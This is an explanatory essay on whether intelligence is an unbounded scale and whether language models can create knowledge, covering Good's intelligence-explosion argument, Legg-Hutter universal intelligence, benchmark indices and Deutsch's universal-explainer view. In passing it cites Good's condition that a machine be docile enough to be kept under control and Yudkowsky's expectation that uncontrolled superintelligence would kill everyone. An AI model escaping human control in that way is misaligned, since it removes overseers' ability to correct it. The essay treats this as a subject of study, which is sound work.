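# Does intelligence have limits, and can statistical models create knowledge?

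## The two claims and the terms they use

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of machine ability at which a system would far surpass people, or even large groups of experts, on virtually all cognitive tasks. Intelligence here means the ability to reach goals and solve problems across many kinds of task. The definition covers only what a system can do, not whether it is conscious.

People who forecast superintelligence usually assume that intelligence can rise far above the human level and that machines can get there by learning from data. Sceptics make two claims in response. First, they deny that intelligence is an unbounded continuum, meaning a scale on which people sit somewhere in the middle and machines can keep rising. Second, they deny that stochastic models generate knowledge. A stochastic (or statistical) model is fitted to data, assigns probabilities to outcomes and can produce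 samples. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are stochastic models, and sceptics say they can rearrange what people already know but cannot add to it.

The two claims are independent, though people often treat them as one because either would be a reason to doubt that today's AI is on its way to superintelligence. Someone could believe that intelligence has no limit that matters and still regard language models as a dead end, or accept that language models make real discoveries but expect them to reach a limit soon.

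### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Both claims bear on an argument that the British statistician I. J. Good published in the 1960s. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His reasoning then takes only a few lines. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

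1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so the machine is better at it than any person.
3. The machine can therefore design a machine better than any that people can design. People designed the first one, so the new machine can be better than the first.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, and the process repeats.
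5. Repetition carries machine intelligence far beyond the human level. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".
6. People need never invent anything again, since machines can do the inventing.

Good did not state that the process must repeat. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the whole argument depends on this repetition, in which one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each must be better than the last at AI research in particular. Good also attached a condition to the final step, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which Vernor Vinge quoted in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good thought it more probable than not that such a machine would arrive in the twentieth century, but it did not. He was closer on the hardware, which he expected to be vast artificial neural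 circuitry.

The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument in a way that exposes its weak points. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates three premises: that there will be AI at the human level, that people will soon extend it to something above the most intelligent human, and that this will soon grow into something as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The third premise depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument. Without it, machines could keep improving forever without an intelligence explosion. If a 10% gain in one generation yields only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, every machine is better than its designer, but all the gains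 together compound to only about 21%.

Sceptics who say that intelligence is not an unbounded continuum can object to Good's argument at several points. If there is no single scale of intelligence, "far surpass all the intellectual activities" may have no definite meaning. If the scale has a top, the repeated improvement stops there, and if the top is close to the human level, humans are not left far behind. If intelligence brings little power, the explosion could happen but change the world less than Good thought.

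Those who say that stochastic models do not generate knowledge object to an earlier step in the argument, the supposition that people build an ultraintelligent machine, or at least that they could build one with present methods. Designing a better machine requires discovering something new, which on this view a language model cannot do. The objection does not affect the rest of the argument if it is applied to some other kind of machine.

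One can also reject the intelligence explosion without taking a position on either claim. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come near the human level. He disputes only that intelligence would then grow so fast for so long.

Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines think faster but not better. In a 1996 version of the speed explosion by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, computing speed doubles after every two years of work by researchers. Once the researchers are human-level machines running on the computers they are improving, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Yudkowsky has since dropped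 the argument from hardware trends, and physics rules out infinitely many doublings. The distinction still matters because a limit on how well a system can think would not by itself restrict how fast it thinks or how many copies of it can run.

### Four questions inside the first claim

"Intelligence is not an unbounded continuum" packs several things into one sentence. It helps to ask about them separately:

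- Is intelligence one scale, so that any two systems can be ranked on it?
- Does the scale have a top?
- How far above people is the top?
- Does more intelligence bring more power to change the world?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, treats several questions about the limits of intelligence together. Kelly (2017) sets five "heresies" against what he takes to be the orthodox belief in superhuman AI. Three of them are that intelligence is not a single dimension, that its dimensions are not infinite, and that intelligences are only one factor in progress. These answer the questions about the scale, the top and the power of intelligence. Kelly doesn't say in any of the five how far above people the top might be, and a finite top could still be far above them.

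Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence devised by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses the score as a partial formal basis for its discussion of superintelligence. On this measure, intelligence is a single scale, because every agent gets a number. The scale also has a top, because a theoretical agent called AIXI, which real computers can only approximate, gets the maximum score by definition. But the definition does not supply a score for human beings, so it does not show how far people are below AIXI. A high average also does not show what a system could accomplish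 on one planet with limited energy and time. Genewein and colleagues write that superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and that it would not be certain to cure ageing or restore the climate.

Few people believe that intelligence is literally unbounded. In some models of an intelligence explosion, a curve goes to infinity at a finite date, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen; the modellers expect the curve to stop fitting before then. Chalmers also accepts that physics sets limits, but thinks human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near them. So most of the disagreement is about how far the limits are above human intelligence and what a system could do with the extra intelligence.

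### How a language model works

The second claim concerns a particular kind of machine, and judging it requires some idea of the mechanism. A large language model is a neural network, that is, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Its input is a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Its output is a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one:

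$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. Given "The kettle is", a model might assign 50% to "boiling", 10% to "on" and a tiny probability to "Portuguese" (the figures are invented). A program then draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This random draw is called sampling, and the word "stochastic" refers to it. The higher the temperature, the more often the program draws unlikely tokens.

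The network gets these probabilities from pretraining, in which engineers run it over an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and have it predict each token from the ones before. The penalty for each prediction is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts all the parameters in the direction that lowers the penalty. Nobody programs grammar, geography or algebra into the network, so it captures them only as far as doing so made the next token easier to predict.

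A pretrained model continues text, so developers train it further to answer questions and solve problems, usually with some examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, something scores them, and the algorithm changes the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The score may come from human ratings, a second model that predicts such ratings, or a verifier. A verifier is anything that checks a proposed answer, such as a test that runs a computer program or a proof checker that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows.

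After pretraining, a language model's probabilities estimate how human-written text continues. Reinforcement learning changes them to favour outputs that scored well, whether or not anyone has written anything like them. The model is still stochastic in the sense defined above, but it is no longer accurate to say that it predicts the next word of its training text.

### The model and the system around it

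People today seldom use a model alone. Developers connect it to tools such as a search engine, a programming environment or laboratory software. The model writes a command, the tool carries it out, and the result becomes part of the text the model continues. This can give the model information that was in no training set, such as the outcome of an experiment that finished a minute earlier. Developers can also run the model many times and keep only the answers that pass a verifier.

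This can make a large difference. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of writing a correct proof of some theorem. A single sample will almost certainly be wrong. But if the model is sampled 5,000 times and a proof checker discards the failures, the chance of getting a correct proof is above 99% (if the attempts are independent, which real attempts are only roughly). The model's parameters are the same in both cases. The bare predictor's probable output is therefore a poor guide to what the system can find. Recent mathematical results from AI, many of which a proof checker can verify, come from models with a good deal of machinery around them.

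Many arguments against knowledge from statistical models apply only to the bare predictor. An argument that begins "a language model outputs the most probable continuation" is about pretraining and sampling. It needs extra premises to apply to a model after reinforcement learning, and still more to apply to a system with tools and a verifier. A sceptic can reply that the system's knowledge comes from the verifier or the people who built it, which may be right but is a different argument.

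"Stochastic parrot", the best-known phrase in this debate, originally described the bare predictor. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published in 2021 by the linguist Emily Bender with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, according to probabilities of how the forms combine, "without any reference to meaning". They argued that readers find sense in the result because people habitually read text as the work of someone who means something by it. Much of the paper is about other matters, including the environmental impact of training and the biases in large uncurated collections of text. People now use "stochastic parrot" to mean that a model can only repeat what it has read, but the paper's claim about meaning is compatible with a model producing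 sentences that nobody has written before. The paper was also written before developers routinely combined language models with verifiers and tools.

### Who holds which view

Among the sceptics:

- David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, holds that people can already understand anything that can be understood, and that fitting a model to data does not create explanations. He accepts that a machine could be a thinker of the human kind, once someone works out how to program one.
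- Kelly denies that "smarter than humans" means anything definite, and thinks that thought alone yields limited progress.
- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread over decades as earlier general technologies did, and that power over the world matters more than intelligence as such.
- Bender holds that a system with access only to the form of language does not learn what the language means.

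On the other side:

- Good held that the first ultraintelligent machine would set off an explosion.
- Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), thinks that the rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence would probably be quick. In a growth model of his that Thorstad cites, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and passes every finite level at 18.
- Yudkowsky expects machines to go far beyond people, and expects this to kill everyone unless developers first learn to control what such machines aim for.
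- Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as a single measurable quantity with a theoretical maximum. With their co-authors on the DeepMind report, they think it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, at least where many AI systems work together.

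## Whether intelligence is a single scale

A chart in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* shows intelligence as a line running from small animals through geniuses and on towards machines. This chart is Kelly's main target in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). He compares it to a picture of evolution that biologists have abandoned, a ladder with fish below reptiles, reptiles below mammals and people at the top. Every living species is the product of some three billion years of successful reproduction, so in Kelly's view a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. He prefers a disc-shaped diagram, with the earliest life at the centre and every living species somewhere on the rim.

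Kelly thinks intelligence is not a single scale. He describes a mind as a bundle of abilities, each with its own scale. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a blue whale, but nobody has a measurement that could do this. Zoologists instead measure many different abilities, and an animal that does badly on most of them may do very well on one. Kelly says a squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns.

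Kelly also argues from engineering that designers cannot optimise everything at once, so a mind built to do everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He expects AI to exceed people in many dimensions too, but writes that "no one entity will do all we do better".

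These arguments are hard to reconcile. Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, but in his engineering argument he predicts that nobody will build a machine that does everything people do, and does it better. Such a machine would be smarter than humans in a clear enough sense, so his prediction makes sense only if the concept has a meaning.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks most of Kelly's objections come from one underlying picture. In a 2017 essay, since updated on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, he calls Bostrom's picture "deistic" because it puts rocks at one end of a single dimension and something close to omniscience at the other. He contrasts it with an evolutionary picture, in which intelligence means adaptation to a small part of the space of all possible problems, and different intelligences coexist as species do. Hoel asks the reader to imagine an organism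 fitter than every existing species in that species' own habitat. It would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. One can define such a creature, but evolution could never produce it, and Hoel says the same of superintelligence.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Hoel supports the evolutionary picture with David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem. According to the theorem, every algorithm performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so any gain on one class of problems is offset by losses on the rest. Mathematicians have proved versions for search, optimisation and learning from examples.

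The learning version is easy to check by hand in a small case. With two inputs, *a* and *b*, there are four functions that give each input a value of 0 or 1. A learner sees the value at *a* and has to guess the value at *b*. It can follow one of four fixed rules: guess the same value, guess the opposite, always guess 0, or always guess 1.

| Function | Value at *a* | Value at *b* | Same again | Opposite | Always 0 | Always 1 |
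|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| f₂ | 0 | 1 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| f₃ | 1 | 0 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| f₄ | 1 | 1 | right | wrong | wrong | right |

Every rule is right for two functions out of four, and a learner that tosses a coin is also right half the time on average. More data would not help, because with a hundred inputs and ninety-nine known values, half of the functions that fit the data give 0 for the last input and half give 1.

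All this depends on counting the functions equally. Suppose the world produces f₁ and f₄ 40% of the time each, and f₂ and f₃ 10% of the time each. "Same again" is then right 80% of the time, "opposite" 20%, and the two constant rules 50%. "Same again" does best because its rule matches the kind of regularity this world has.

The actual world is far more regular than the collection of all possible problems, which has almost no regularity. Of all strings of 100 zeros and ones, fewer than one in a million have a description shorter than 80 binary digits, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings and fewer than 2⁸⁰ such descriptions. So nearly all the problems the theorem averages over have no pattern to find. The theorem is true of that average, but one mind can still be better than another at the problems that come up in the actual world.

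Hoel largely accepts this. He says he doesn't want to rely on the theorem directly, and appeals instead to a looser principle that adapting a brain or network to one purpose handicaps it for others. His evidence was that networks trained on one task did badly on another, and that in work by the AI researcher Julian Togelius no simple game-playing program did well across a range of computer games. This evidence is now out of date, and Hoel has added a note conceding that individual systems do well across many tasks. He expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

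A reader commenting under the essay identifies what seems to me the main gap in the principle. Kelly's engineering argument has the same gap.

Improving a design at one task has to make it worse at another only when the design is already about as good as it can be. Something useless at everything can improve at everything. People are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and may still be far from that limit. The comment adds that software can rearrange itself for the task at hand, which an orca cannot do.

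### The Legg-Hutter score

Anyone who wants a single scale has to decide how much each problem counts. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made the best-known proposal:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning anything that takes in the history so far and picks the next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment. It fixes the probability of each observation and reward, given what has happened up to then.
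- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in binary digits of the shortest program that produces a description of it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight. Each extra digit halves it, so an environment of 10 digits has a weight of about a thousandth and one of 20 digits about a millionth.

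One of their sample environments is a game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and do better.

Legg and Hutter weight the environments because infinitely many can't be counted equally, and because they regard a preference for simple hypotheses (Occam's razor) as part of intelligence. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't make all agents equal on this score, because simple environments have patterns and are weighted more heavily.

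Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low, since chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation would score higher. AIXI scores highest, and Legg and Hutter suggest that people might score below some machine-learning algorithms. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, set out to turn the definition into a practical test.

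Some critics reject the weighting altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A more damaging objection concerns what "simple" means, even if we accept the razor.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so $K$ is defined relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter point out that a translator of fixed length lets one machine run another's programs, so changing machines adds at most that length to any $K$. The added length matters little when the complexities are large, but a translator of 20 binary digits can still change an environment's weight in the score by a factor of a million.

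*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the weights given to different environments. For example, an environment could have two buttons, and the agent's first press would bring either full reward forever or nothing forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the total weight, every agent that starts with the good button scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do. With similar constructions, Leike and Hutter show that an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum and that AIXI can score close to zero. They conclude that the score, which Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective".

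Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. If we required short translators to and from some standard machine, we would still have to choose the standard machine, and the requirement may not exclude the bad cases. One of their constructions makes AIXI stick to a fixed policy unless its expected reward falls below some threshold. With the threshold at a thousandth of the maximum, ten extra digits are enough to run the ordinary machine's programs on the rigged one.

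Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, thinks the problem extends beyond this score. A program's behaviour depends on the hardware that interprets it, so a claim about software's performance is incomplete unless it specifies the interpreter. He proposes treating the mind as part of its environment, and preferring the policy that rules out the fewest possibilities over the one with the shortest description. From this he derives an upper bound on intelligent behaviour that he calls objective. But the bound holds only within a fixed vocabulary for describing the world, and he assumes that all tasks in that vocabulary are equally likely, so his scheme still depends on a choice about which tasks count and how much.

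Genewein and colleagues don't use the score literally. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could count only tasks of current and future human interest. The score is then no longer neutral, because someone has to decide which tasks interest people, but the restriction is reasonable if the question is whether machines will outdo people at science, business or war.

### What test scores show

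In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who scored high on one mental test tended to score high on others. He explained this with a general factor, now called *g*. In the simplest version, each test score is part *g* and part something specific to the test. If *g* correlates 0.8 with vocabulary and 0.7 with arithmetic (invented figures), vocabulary and arithmetic should correlate 0.56 with each other (0.8 × 0.7). The pattern Spearman found has held up for more than a century, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that human abilities are largely unrelated.

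In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay on his site Notes from the Circus, Mike Brock accepts these correlations but disputes the usual interpretation of them. In 2006 the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that separate mental processes that help one another develop will produce the same correlations without a general factor. Brock also draws on Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that a quantity must have amounts that add up, as lengths do. IQ scores don't add up this way. They place a person relative to the average of a reference group, so a score of 140 is not twice 70. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. The step from topaz to corundum on that scale about doubles the hardness, while the next step, to diamond, about quadruples it.

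The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, does something similar for AI models. It rests on a method that Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2025, which Genewein and colleagues call benchmark stitching. The method gives each model one number for capability, $C_m$, and each benchmark a difficulty, $D_b$, and a slope, $\alpha_b$, and fits them all at once so that the model's score on the benchmark comes out close to

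$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Epoch AI rates models' capability and benchmarks' difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because the benchmarks overlap, Epoch can compare two models that never took the same test. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Epoch puts GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167.

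Kelly wrote in 2017 that he had asked many AI experts for evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially, and that they all agreed there were no metrics for intelligence. There is now at least a metric of benchmark performance, and few people would dispute how it ranks models. But it calls for the same caution as *g*. Newer models have usually had more computing power and more training of all kinds, so their scores on different benchmarks would rise together even if the underlying skills were largely unrelated, much as height and vocabulary rise together in children. The metric's zero point is also arbitrary, so a score of 150 does not mean 20% more intelligence than a score of 125.

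A single number also hides how uneven an AI's skills are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, and to make errors, even in its strong areas, that few people would make. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but those scores indicate other abilities only because the two go together in humans. So neither an excellent test result nor a silly mistake shows whether a machine has broad ability. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), also calls AI an "alien intelligence" and argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it.

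Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that any overall score is arbitrary. They argue that for every model that combines the skills into one number, someone could devise another model that is about as plausible but gives a very different result.

### From many dimensions to no superintelligence

Even if intelligence has hundreds of dimensions with no correct way to weight them, something could still be more intelligent than people. Some pairs, such as a squirrel and a person, would be impossible to rank. But if one system is at least as good as another on every dimension and better on some, it ranks higher under any choice of positive weights.

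However, Leike and Hutter prove that no agent surpasses another in this way over all computable environments. If two agents behave differently, there is some situation in which they choose different actions. One can then define an environment that leads to that situation and gives full reward forever to whichever agent one wants to favor, and nothing to the other. Even an agent that does nothing is unbeatable in an environment that rewards doing nothing. The comparison therefore has to be limited to the dimensions that matter, and people have to specify which those are. The usual definitions of superintelligence do this by referring to virtually all cognitive tasks, or to tasks of human interest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rightly call such a standard anthropocentric, but someone who wants to know whether a machine could replace human scientists has no reason to care how well it does at tasks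 that matter only to other animals.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares rely on a weaker claim than this. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "No". They accept that capabilities can hit plateaus and that more intelligence may not always mean more power. But they note that there is a clear gap between people and chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a scalar either, and they think a similar gap could open between machines and people. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, points out that people took over the planet even though chimpanzees have better working memory and his rabbit distinguishes sounds better than he does.

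The chimpanzee comparison answers the argument from many dimensions, since it shows that a creature can lose on several dimensions and still come out far ahead. It doesn't show that machines will do so. Brock complains in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* that comparisons with animals give the listener a picture of helplessness but no account of which capacities produce it, or of how a machine's accomplishments would become power over people who may oppose it. It is fair to ask for that account, and the chimpanzee comparison can't provide it.

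Good's argument for an intelligence explosion also largely survives without a single scale because, as Ord observed, it requires each machine to be better than the last only at AI research, not at everything. The critique is more damaging to claims about amounts of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that without a linear ordering, intelligence itself cannot grow exponentially. Chalmers's proportionality thesis has the same problem, because a proportionate increase in intelligence is meaningless unless amounts of intelligence can be compared as ratios. A forecaster can avoid this problem by measuring something else, such as the computing power needed to reach a given test score, but then has to argue that it is what matters.

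Loose comparisons of intelligence don't need a precise scale. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* describes concepts as "bundles of useful correlations". On this view, one can say that Mike Tyson is stronger than somebody's grandmother without having a theory of strength or knowing how to weigh grip against stamina.

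## Whether human understanding already has unlimited reach

People understand things that chimpanzees never could, which suggests that a machine might understand things that people never could. David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no machine could surpass people in this way.

Deutsch was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be as far beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main passages. Deutsch gave more of the reasoning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in Patel's interview *David Deutsch*. Put in order, the argument goes like this:

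1. Computation is universal. Some computers can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory, and the human brain is one of them.
2. Whatever can be explained at all can be explained to a universal explainer, Deutsch's term for a being that can understand anything that can be understood.
3. People are universal explainers.
4. So a machine could not understand anything that people could not. It could exceed them only in speed and memory.
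5. People can add speed and memory to themselves, with pencil and paper, computers, or some day hardware connected to the brain.
6. So no machine need be fundamentally more intelligent than people.

Step 2 is true by definition. The argument depends almost entirely on whether people are universal explainers and on how much a difference in speed and memory could matter.

### Computing and understanding

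In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine, given the right tape, can imitate any other. Most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis that such a machine can carry out any step-by-step calculation.

The psychologists Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, give two reasons to think that human minds are universal in this sense. First, Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. Second, people can use and reason about systems that mathematicians have proved universal, some of which have fewer than two dozen rules. Rule and Piantadosi argue that people could not do this if their minds were less than universal. They regard concepts as computations, so on their view humans can in principle grasp any concept,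 though they add that real minds face strong limits on resources.

A brain is not strictly universal, because it has a finite number of states, while Turing's machine has an unlimited tape. One LessWrong commenter raises this objection against Deutsch, and another replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it. The reply seems fair, since people call laptops universal even though their memory is also finite. But it implies that the universal system is a person together with a growing external memory, such as paper.

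A bigger problem is that a system can be universal and understand nothing. Rule 110 is a table with eight entries that gives the next state of each cell in a row, on or off, from its present state and those of its two neighbours. With a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation. A clerk could work through a calculation in quantum theory by applying the table by hand for years, without learning that it was about physics.

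Deutsch treats the brain's hardware and its software separately. In his view, a laptop is a universal computer but not an explainer, because it lacks the right program. Turing's result therefore supports only the hardware half of the argument, and the claim that human software has no blind spots needs separate support.

Nobody has yet given explanatory universality an exact definition or a proof, and Turing's universality has both. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to state a version of the claim for researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks. They call a concept "alien" if a machine relies on it but people could not understand it even with the best translation. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, modelled on Deutsch, is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an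 intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. A weaker version replaces "everything" with "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi call both versions conjectures, offer no arguments that either is true, and leave it to others to work out what an explanatory complexity class is.

Deutsch has an argument against blind spots that come from specialised hardware. He imagines extraterrestrials with a part of the brain adapted to concepts that people lack. That part must be some kind of computer, connected to the rest of the brain by signals and chemicals. An artificial device that computed the same signals would do the same job, so surgeons could in principle fit one to a person. This may well be right, but it shows only that people could become able to understand the alien concepts. The question was whether people can already understand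 them, and a person with a new brain part is rather different from the people it was about.

### Cognitive closure

His other argument is that a realm that only superhumans can explain is no better than the supernatural. If we allowed one into our picture of the world, he writes, we might as well have kept the Greek gods. The argument assumes that all regularities in nature have explanations, as the physicist Howard Barnum puts it in his 2012 review of *The Beginning of Infinity*. But even if an explanation exists, humans may not be able to grasp it.

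The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks people have already met a problem they can't solve. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if that mind can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. A monkey may be able to grasp things a rat can't, but it presumably can't grasp the property of being an electron. McGinn sees no reason to expect humans to be free of such limits, since their minds are biological products like their bodies.

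McGinn's example is consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must explain why brain activity comes with experience. Introspection acquaints people with the experience but not with its link to the brain, and observing a brain reveals only more facts about brains. He also argues that a theory of how brains produce experience would cover a bat's experience of echolocation, and nobody could understand that part without knowing what the experience is like. People can't know that, so he concludes that they probably can't understand the theory either.

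If McGinn is right, the missing theory is a true scientific theory about a natural property, but people are unable to form it. That wouldn't make the theory supernatural, just as monkeys' inability to conceive of electrons doesn't make electrons supernatural. Deutsch can reply that people are universal explainers and monkeys are not, but that is the point in dispute.

Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals for a different reason. He argued that a monkey doesn't understand the question about electrons either, whereas people can at least ask about consciousness. McGinn had allowed for this, noting that a child may see that there is a problem but be unable to formulate the answer. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, in the journal *Minds and Machines*, also defends McGinn against Dennett by distinguishing closure that involves language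 from closure that does not.

Deutsch has a stronger argument when he asks for a specific reason in each case. Anyone can say of any problem that it may be beyond us, so he gives the claim no weight unless it comes with an explanation. Such claims also have a poor record. McGinn himself reports that John Locke thought the true science of matter was permanently out of reach because people's ideas of matter come from perception. McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong.

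The philosopher Maarten Boudry and his co-authors distinguish bare brains from brains supported by external aids, and argue that people can get past limits of this kind by combining these aids without end. So they think anyone who declares a problem a mystery should have to show that no possible combination of aids would bring people closer to solving it. Nobody could survey all the aids that people might ever invent, so a failure to show this is weak evidence that people can solve everything.

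In *Limits of Intelligence* (2025), McGinn argues that reality is limited, so intelligence must eventually run out of things to master. He guesses that people are about nine tenths of the way there, and he doesn't expect other minds to be far ahead of ours. He compares reality to checkers, where he thinks there is nothing left to learn once you know the rules. But a person can know the rules of a game and still play it badly. McGinn doubts that vastly superior aliens would be much better than people at chess, yet chess programs that follow the same rules have long been far stronger than any human player. Working out the consequences of the rules takes a great deal of computation, so speed and memory help.

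### Differences between people

Patel argued to Deutsch that if everyone is a universal explainer, everyone should be able to understand whatever the cleverest people understand. Yet by Patel's figures, some 21 to 24% of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people cannot total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing, as Deutsch did.

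Deutsch says that human understanding already has unlimited reach in principle. Brain damage can put tasks out of reach, but he thinks too many people struggle for defective hardware to be the explanation. He concludes that their difficulty must be in the software, meaning the ideas they have and the ones they want to acquire. He mentions an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Some of his relatives, forced to migrate, soon spoke languages they had never expected or wanted to learn.

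Patel then brought up identical twins who grew up in different families. Their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, he said, roughly what you get by testing one person on two different days. Deutsch replied that the cause might be some unknown trait the twins share, perhaps in their appearance, that affects how adults treat them at a certain age. Patel objected that parents would have to respond reliably to something no researcher has identified. This is a good objection, especially to Deutsch, because he holds that a good explanation is hard to vary, and almost any unknown trait would fit his explanation equally well.

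The evidence from twins doesn't refute him, though, because he allows that software can be genetic, or present from the start, and says only that people can change it later. So learning might remove even a strongly inherited difference in IQ.

The exchange does show that being "universal" guarantees little in practice. On Deutsch's account, two people with equally good hardware can differ so much in software that one founds a field and the other cannot read a form. Machines could then differ from people in the same way. The only hardware differences that matter are speed and memory, but a machine might also start with better ideas and habits of thought. Deutsch would say that people could learn these from the machine, and they could if they had enough time and patience.

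### A trillion steps by hand

A person doing one step a second without rest would need about 31,700 years to finish a computation of a trillion (10¹²) simple steps, some six times as long as writing has existed. A computer that does a billion steps a second would finish in under 17 minutes.

A trillion steps is not a lot by present standards. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model that uses 500 billion parameters needs about a trillion operations per token. A person working by hand at one operation per second would need 31,700 years for each token.

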